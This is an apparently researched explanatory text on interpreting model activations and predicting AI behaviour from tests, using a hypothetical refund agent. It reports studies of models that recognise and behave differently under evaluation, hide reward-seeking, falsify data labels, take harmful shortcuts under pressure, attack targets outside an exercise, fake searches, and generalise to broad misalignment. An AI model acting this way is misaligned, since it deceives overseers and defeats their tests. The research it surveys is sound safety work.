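To build a linear probe for the refund agent, an engineer would record the agent's activations *h* just before each decision and label each case by whether the customer mentioned a lawyer. Training then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w* · *h* + *b* high for the cases that mention a lawyer and low for the others. A probe takes so little compute that it can run on every token. Probes typically fail by finding information that the network doesn't use. The agent has to read the message to answer it, so its activations will probably contain some trace of the customer's mention of a lawyer even if that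 mention has no effect on the payment.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The engineer runs the agent on a message containing a sentence about a lawyer, and on the same message without that sentence. The engineer then repeats the first run but overwrites the activations in one part of the network with those from the second. If the agent becomes less likely to pay, that part carried information the payment depended on. The result depends heavily on the choice of messages. If the two messages also differ in tone, the effect may come from the tone. Patching can also miss a part that matters when another part carries the same information.

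With both of these methods, the researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. One half of it converts *h* into a long list of strengths *z*ⱼ, and the other half uses them to rebuild the activation as *ĥ* = *c* + Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ, where *c* is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ⱼ|

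The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the learned directions features and label each one afterwards by examining the inputs on which it is strongest. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that works well may fail when the data change. The dictionary may also lack a feature for what an overseer needs to find.

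Circuit tracing uses such features to explain one particular output. Researchers calculate gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if each feature were slightly stronger or weaker. They keep the features with the largest estimated effects and draw arrows between them to make an attribution graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used one to investigate a puzzling answer from Claude Opus 4.6 during a pre-release audit. A user had asked the model to do a calculation with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. According to the paper, the graph showed that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, and that a feature for "ends in 91" then outweighed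 one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

An attribution graph covers a single output and leaves out anything its feature dictionary doesn't capture. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, so researchers still need to alter the features to find out what a large change would do.

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser (AV) receives an activation and writes a text *t* about it, and the reconstructor (AR) reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error:

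*L* = E[ ‖*h* − AR(*t*)‖² ], with *t* sampled from AV(*h*)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. When the researchers started with unmodified copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first fine-tuned both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. After this step the texts accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

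NLAs take a lot of computation to train and run. For one open model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with a noticeable decline only for the largest model they tested. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, averaged activations over many tokens so that fewer readings were needed. This helped to detect made-up records that ran over a long stretch of text, but it diluted a secret word that was prominent at only one point.

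NLAs typically fail by producing false statements. In one example, a passage about Korean history led the verbaliser to name a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. But they could check only claims about the input text, because claims about the model's reasoning have no such text to check against.

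The loss rewards a text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text describes it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. Chalnev's texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. In an artificial setting where researchers knew the truth, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors developed private codes, in which false wording helped to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

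### When a reading explains behaviour

A reading counts as an explanation only if an intervention on it changes the behaviour as predicted. Suppose a probe finds a "lawyer" direction in the refund agent. The engineer removes that direction from the activations and predicts that the agent will pay about 30% of doubtful claims that mention a lawyer, down from 90%, because it pays 30% of those that don't mention one. If the rate stays at 90%, the agent wasn't relying on that direction, or it could get the same information another way. If removing a random direction of the same size also lowers the rate to 30%, the intervention has probably just damaged the model. The engineer should also check that the agent still pays valid claims that don't mention a lawyer.

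Many readings fail this kind of test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with pairs of prompts that call for different verb forms. The researchers took the five selected features *J* and replaced their strengths in the original prompt's activation *h*ᵣ with those from a donor prompt's activation *h*_d:

*h*ᵣ′ = *h*ᵣ + Σ over *J* of ( *z*ⱼ(*h*_d) − *z*ⱼ(*h*ᵣ) ) *d*ⱼ

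If these features had determined the verb, the edit would have made the model prefer the donor's form. With standard SAEs, this happened for none of the 512 prompts on GPT-2 and none of the 264 on another small model, Pythia-160M. With two modified versions of the dictionary, it happened for about 9% and 7% of the GPT-2 prompts. The information may have been in the dictionary's reconstruction error, which the edit left in place, or spread over more than five features. Either way, an overseer who read those five features would not have found what controlled the verb.

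### Planned rhymes and unspoken words

Research on rhyming in language models has given clearer results. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model started writing the second line, its activations at the end of the first represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the study on Opus 4.6 with an NLA. The NLA's text for the line break mentioned a rabbit, so they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. With a large enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

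The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. An intervention can therefore fail because it targets the wrong layer, even if the plan exists.

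Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked more generally for concepts that a model uses without writing them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates one matrix for each layer ℓ:

*J*_ℓ = E[ ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t* ]

The derivative measures how a small change at token *t* in layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, *t*′. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to produce a word from effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by this average, *J*_ℓ, and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make more likely, now or later.

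When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself, so they seem to have worked because the model was using the concept to compute the answer, not simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

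The same swap could also change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the predicted answer 76 times, and 101 times when applied at double strength. Swapping number words worked poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently.

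The researchers compare these representations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory which holds that information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work from a neuroscientific perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

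This workspace held about 25 words at a time and never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens therefore shows concepts that the model can report or reason with, but can miss information that the model uses automatically. If the refund agent has learned to pay whenever a lawyer appears, without further inference, its decision might not depend on anything in the list.

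### Image generators and game-playing agents

Researchers can apply the same tests to systems that don't produce text. In *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a fast text-to-image diffusion model, using the changes that individual blocks of the network make to its activations while it removes noise. The features the autoencoders found were interpretable, and altering them changed the generated pictures. One block mainly handled composition, another added local detail, and a third handled colour, lighting and style. These features help explain how a picture takes shape, but they are not the kind of plan for later actions that researchers have looked for in agents.

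*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete search for a plan in a network's activations. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Each level had an 8 × 8 grid and four boxes. The network had three layers, each of which ran three times before every move. It was trained for 250 million steps without a search procedure or an explicit model of the game.

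Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would record two things for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it, with "never" as a possible value for either. They trained probes to predict these values on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, taking the correct labels from the rest of each game. Each probe had only 160 weights and used only the activations for the square in question, yet it did far better than similar probes that used the board itself. The future moves were therefore easy to read from the network's activations but not from its input.

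Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first represented a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route was blocked. The researchers also altered the represented plan, which steered the agent into carrying out the plan they had chosen. An overseer could thus see several moves in advance where the agent planned to push a box, and could check that reading by altering the represented plan and seeing whether the agent followed the new one.

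Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program, keeping only the network that proposes a move in one pass. They selected 22,500 puzzles, from a set of 900,000, that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They prepared for activation patching by making small changes to each position, such as removing a piece, and kept changes that altered the stronger network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one.

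Leela keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Patching its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 squares without an obvious role averaged 0.55. A probe also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

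One of the network's attention heads, which move information between squares, often carried information from that later move back to the first one. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, although the network has about 1.5 million such connections. The evidence was weaker for puzzles where the opponent did not reply on the square of the first move, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several alternative lines, but the results varied greatly with the position.

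A network may not act on a plan that exists in its activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied "forgotten" puzzles, where the network finds the right move partway through its layers and then drops it because learned preferences override the look-ahead. An overseer who read the middle layers would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the right move.

People can also learn things from activations that they did not know to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which learned entirely by playing itself, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions and became better at solving them. Four people are too few to show how large the benefit is, but the result suggests that people can understand a network's concepts even when they don't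 match human ones. It also shows how much work this takes, since the grandmasters were among the best chess players in the world.

### Signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA texts mentioned the foreign language long before the model wrote in it, as though the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples are good evidence for the NLA's reading because they are independent of the NLA.

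The researchers also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not mention. They tested Opus 4.6 on seven evaluations of its alignment and nine of its capabilities. They chose 50 tokens at random from each response, generated an NLA text for each token, and had a second model judge whether the text showed awareness of being tested. They counted a response as aware if at least one of its 50 texts showed this awareness.

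By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned a test. Written mentions exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour while coding. In ordinary use of claude.ai, the rate was below 1%.

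The 50-token rule makes the absolute percentages hard to interpret. If the judge wrongly flagged only one text in a thousand, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The low rate in ordinary use suggests that such errors are rare there, but test questions may produce more of them because they look like exams. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test it detected less than was visible in the written reasoning, probably because 50 tokens were a small part of a long response.

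Comparisons between conditions are more informative. When researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, the NLA measure rose in all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they weakened that representation. When they rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in every one, though several differences were small enough to be chance.

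These checks show that the readings track whether the model recognises a test, but not that this recognition affects its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. When they removed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model's activations during alignment tests, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before.

### Do the readings help with practical tasks?

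Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have often done no better than simpler methods. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. This is understandable, because a probe is trained on the exact distinction it needs to make, while an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations without information about the later task.

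Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) raised a broader criticism in *Would this change your answer?*, which asked whether reading activations helps to predict how a model will respond to a changed prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

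After collecting many such cases, the researchers gave another model the original transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools made the predictions better than those based on the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

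The tools' descriptions usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The NLA texts included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors intervene on the model, because an intervention could reveal the answer directly, so their result is not evidence against patching. It shows that a description of an activation may help little if nobody tests it.

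Bazzani and Mossing found a similar weakness in a small model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model then answered wrongly, they tested whether an NLA text could reveal that the mark had caused the mistake. Performance on this task stopped improving early in training, and a better NLA design did not help. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, or the training may not reward the verbaliser for reporting it. Some other abilities, such as identifying the period in which a book was written, got worse with long training even as the reconstructions improved.

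The reply to these criticisms is that different tasks need different tools. The NLA helped in an audit in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Earlier researchers had trained this model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its replies, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, investigators with NLAs found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. That success rate is still low, and a motive that researchers implant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

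Researchers therefore combine methods. A linear probe is suited to monitoring every conversation for a known risk. An NLA can suggest explanations for unexpected behaviour, and patching or an attribution graph can help check them. Sometimes a cue test is enough, without examining the model's activations.

### Plans are easier to find than goals

Researchers have located agents' plans more reliably than agents' goals, partly because they can soon observe whether an agent takes a planned action. The Sokoban player either pushes the box left or doesn't, so researchers can label thousands of examples and measure how well a probe predicts them. Later moves don't provide a similar label for the goal, because "put the boxes on the targets" and "get the reward for finishing the level" lead to the same pushes. The probes that read the plan cannot tell these goals apart.

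Some experiments have changed information related to a goal. In one, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA text to say that even numbers were penalised and converted the edit into a change in the activations. The model then gave many more odd numbers. A random change of the same size had less effect. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The edit also changed what the model represented as earning a reward, not whether it pursues rewards. Similarly, researchers have redirected a maze-solving network by altering activations that track the position of its target, which is information about the maze rather than the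 goal of reaching the target.

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to locating a goal in a model's activations. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its activations. Removing those concepts largely reversed the improvement, which meets the requirement for a successful intervention. However, the researchers had implanted the principles and knew which words to look for.

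A stronger test would replace one goal with another and check whether the agent's plans change to suit the new goal in many unfamiliar situations, much as replacing France with China changed the answers to several questions. If an engineer replaced "close the complaint" with "pay valid claims" in the refund agent, the agent should start refusing persistent customers with invalid claims and stop wearing down customers with valid ones. None of these studies includes such a test for a goal that a system acquired in ordinary training.

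A constant goal may also be hard to detect with methods that depend on contrast. Probes need examples with and without a property, and patching needs two runs that differ. If the refund agent tries to close the complaint in every conversation, its records contain no examples without that goal. Researchers could instead compare the agent with an earlier version that was trained differently. Blasi Núñez and colleagues made this kind of comparison with NLAs on four models and report largely positive results in recovering the purpose of the fine-tuning. Such a comparison could show an overseer what the developers trained the model to do, but not necessarily which goal it learned.

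## Predicting behaviour from tests

Few overseers have the access or expertise to interpret a model's activations, so most rely on tests. They run the system many times, count its failures and assume it will behave the same way in use. How reliable that assumption is depends on what they want to predict.

### Average error, single outputs and long tasks

The average error of a language model is the easiest thing to predict. Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to small models and then apply to larger ones. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one in 2022:

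*L* ≈ *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and the remaining letters are constants. The estimated value of α is about 0.34, so doubling the number of weights shrinks the middle term by 21%. A developer can use the formula to forecast a model's average error before training it. The shop's manager can't use the forecast to tell whether the new model will misstate the returns policy less often, because the average covers every kind of text.

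A single output is harder to predict. The model usually chooses tokens partly at random, so the same complaint can lead to different drafts. If 2% of drafts misstate the policy, a manager who predicts that the next one will be correct is right 98% of the time but can't tell which drafts will be wrong. The employee has to read them all to find the errors.

Hardest of all is the course of a long task, because each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

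### How errors build up in a loop

Suppose the refund agent succeeds at each step with the same probability, and a task succeeds only if every step does. The chance of completing the task falls quickly as tasks get longer:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, an agent that gets 99% of steps right could complete anywhere from none to 99% of its 100-step tasks. It completes 99% if it gets every step wrong with 1% of customers and makes no mistakes with the rest, and none if it makes exactly one mistake in every task. An overseer therefore can't work out the completion rate from tests of single steps and has to test whole tasks.

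Mistakes in a loop also change which situations come next. Once the refund agent has paid the wrong customer, it has to deal with a conversation that may look like nothing in its training data. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. Let ε be the learner's error rate in situations that the expert encounters, let *T* be the number of steps, and let each bad step cost at most 1. The learner's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

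*T*²ε

The square appears because one early mistake can spoil every later step. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the learner has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at the first step and spoiling all 100, about the same chance of going wrong at the second and spoiling 99, and so on. The expected total is about 5 bad steps, and the general bound is 10.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described a way to train a learner on the situations its own mistakes lead to. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and these examples are added to the training data. If a mistake takes only about one step to correct, the bound on bad steps grows as *T*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. With the same numbers, the bound is 0.1 bad steps instead of 10.

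The shop's records show how employees handled complaints, but they include few cases in which an employee had just paid the wrong customer. An agent that learned only from the records could therefore suffer from the *T*² problem. Reinforcement learning may help, because it lets a model practise in situations that its own actions create, but only if the reward penalises the mistakes that matter.

Drafts can go astray in the same way, but they are short, and the employee can correct one before anything else depends on it.

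### Running a behavioural test

An overseer who wants to know how often a system will fail can test it in four steps:

1. Define the failure precisely enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether it happened. "The agent pays a claim that the written policy excludes" works better than "the agent is too generous".
2. Sample the test conditions from real use, including the tools, the length of the conversations and the customers who lie.
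3. Choose the number of runs according to the failure rate that would matter.
4. Report an upper bound on the failure rate, along with the conditions it applies to.

The number of runs follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We set this to 5% and solve for *p* to get the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

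After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A bound of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure.

The bound rises with each failure in the test:

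| Failures in 3,000 runs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

The bound can be too low for two reasons. If the manager writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, the 3,000 runs measure behaviour in those scenarios well, but for a new kind of complaint the sample size is closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10%. If the person or model judging the runs misses half of the failures, the true bound is twice as high.

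The bigger problem is that the failure rate depends on the test conditions, sometimes very strongly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test by AISI, which gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. Neither figure can be treated as the model's failure rate in general.

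Pressure has a similar effect. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a benchmark that gives agents a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works. On average, the models took the shortcut 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. Giving the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name raised the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the model had information about the tool's harmful consequences. The percentages are out of date because they come from 2025 models, but a shop that tests its agent only on polite customers with simple claims could still miss how it behaves under pressure.

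Nor can the shop rely on tests of its drafts to predict how the model will handle refunds. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* (2025) covers a study in which researchers at Intuit put thirteen open models through ten simulated agent jobs, each with rules that the agent must not break. The scores correlated only moderately with a benchmark of rule-following in chat. Models that were better at refusing general jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) even tended to do slightly worse at keeping the rules as agents. (A change to the runtime can also make old results obsolete.)

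### When a wrong goal passes every test

An agent can pass a test because it has the intended goal, or because it has another goal that leads to the same actions in the test. For example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end, pursuing the wrong goal.

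More runs on levels like those in training would not have exposed this failure. A million successes on such levels would give an upper bound of three failures in a million, but the bound would not apply once the coin was moved. Testing a handful of levels with the coin in the middle would be far more informative. Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

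The shop could easily have the same problem. Suppose every valid claim in its test set includes a photo of the damage and no invalid claim does. An agent that pays any claim with a photo would score 100% on the test, but would pay invalid claims once customers noticed and attached photos to them. To catch this, the manager can use the list of training signals to think of rival goals, then add test cases in which those goals lead to different decisions.

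### When narrow training has broad effects

Tests can also mislead because they cover only the behaviour that someone meant to change. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of open questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes some of the answers, including advice to a bored user to take random expired medicines.

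A test of coding ability would not have revealed any of this. The shop would run a similar risk if it fine-tuned its model on replies that avoid mentioning a restocking fee. It would probably test whether the new replies leave out the fee, but not whether the model had become less honest about product safety.

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users' code is probably malicious in other ways too, so playing a malicious character is an easy way for the model to fit the examples. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. OpenAI researchers later found a feature in a model's activations that was associated with villainous characters and influenced this behaviour. Astral Codex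 Ten describes another follow-up in which a model learned to give birds their 19th-century names. The model then behaved like a 19th-century person in other ways, such as saying that a woman's place was in the home.

The effect doesn't always spread so widely. In August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, which they called "Hacker Opus", cheated on many kinds of graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused to do.

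If that result holds up, the same model would look safe in one set of tests and dangerous in another, depending on whether it could see a grader. An overseer would need to run both sets and find out which one resembles real use.

### When the system recognises the test

Models increasingly detect that they are probably being tested. Early measurements suggested that agents do this more easily than chat models. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study that scored models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 on plain chats, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on agents' transcripts. Agents receive files, web pages and tool results as well as messages, so they have more chances to detect something artificial.

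In November 2026, OpenAI published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study of how six models respond to a warning during a long task. It compares a test called "Respecting Warnings" with similar moments in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

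All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, though we might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. A model's guess about the test's purpose mattered more than the suspicion itself. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will ignore it.

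Hsu and Arnesen also tested this experimentally. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but naming the correct objective raised the score substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it. This result is better evidence than the correlation alone. The comparison with real use is less certain, because they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Exame adds that the awareness rates count suspicions that the models wrote down and do not prove that any model deliberately hid something.

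A more recent model may react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added a line to a test prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The line also reveals what the benchmark measures, so the result fits the OpenAI study better than it first appears to. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

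Evaluation awareness made OpenAI's models look worse and Fable 5.2 look better, so an overseer can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin. Even a very large test may therefore be weak evidence. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 when the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. By the formula above, the second result gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. But in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026)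 mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because of evaluation awareness.

The tests may still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A shop choosing between two suppliers could use the scores to rank their models, but not to forecast how many refunds will go wrong.

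Researchers can also look for test recognition in a model's activations, or try to make the tests harder to recognise.

### Replaying real use

The most thorough attempt to make tests realistic builds them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. These counts serve as a forecast, which the researchers check after release by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

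They tried this with four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, they checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of the change. It was right 84% of the time across all the kinds they tracked. For disallowed content alone, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models.

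The simulation did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its predictions were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. But they beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20, and were no better on average. Many rates had hardly changed, and the simulation did better on those that had. The method is therefore most useful to an overseer when a new model behaves differently from the old one, though the overseer can't know in advance when that will be.

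The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the users' requests the same, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors did come from the environment. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

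Replayed conversations are also much harder to recognise as tests. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the conventional evaluations as tests, but also 5.38% of real conversations, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. For the replayed conversations, the share labelled as tests and two other measures of evaluation awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

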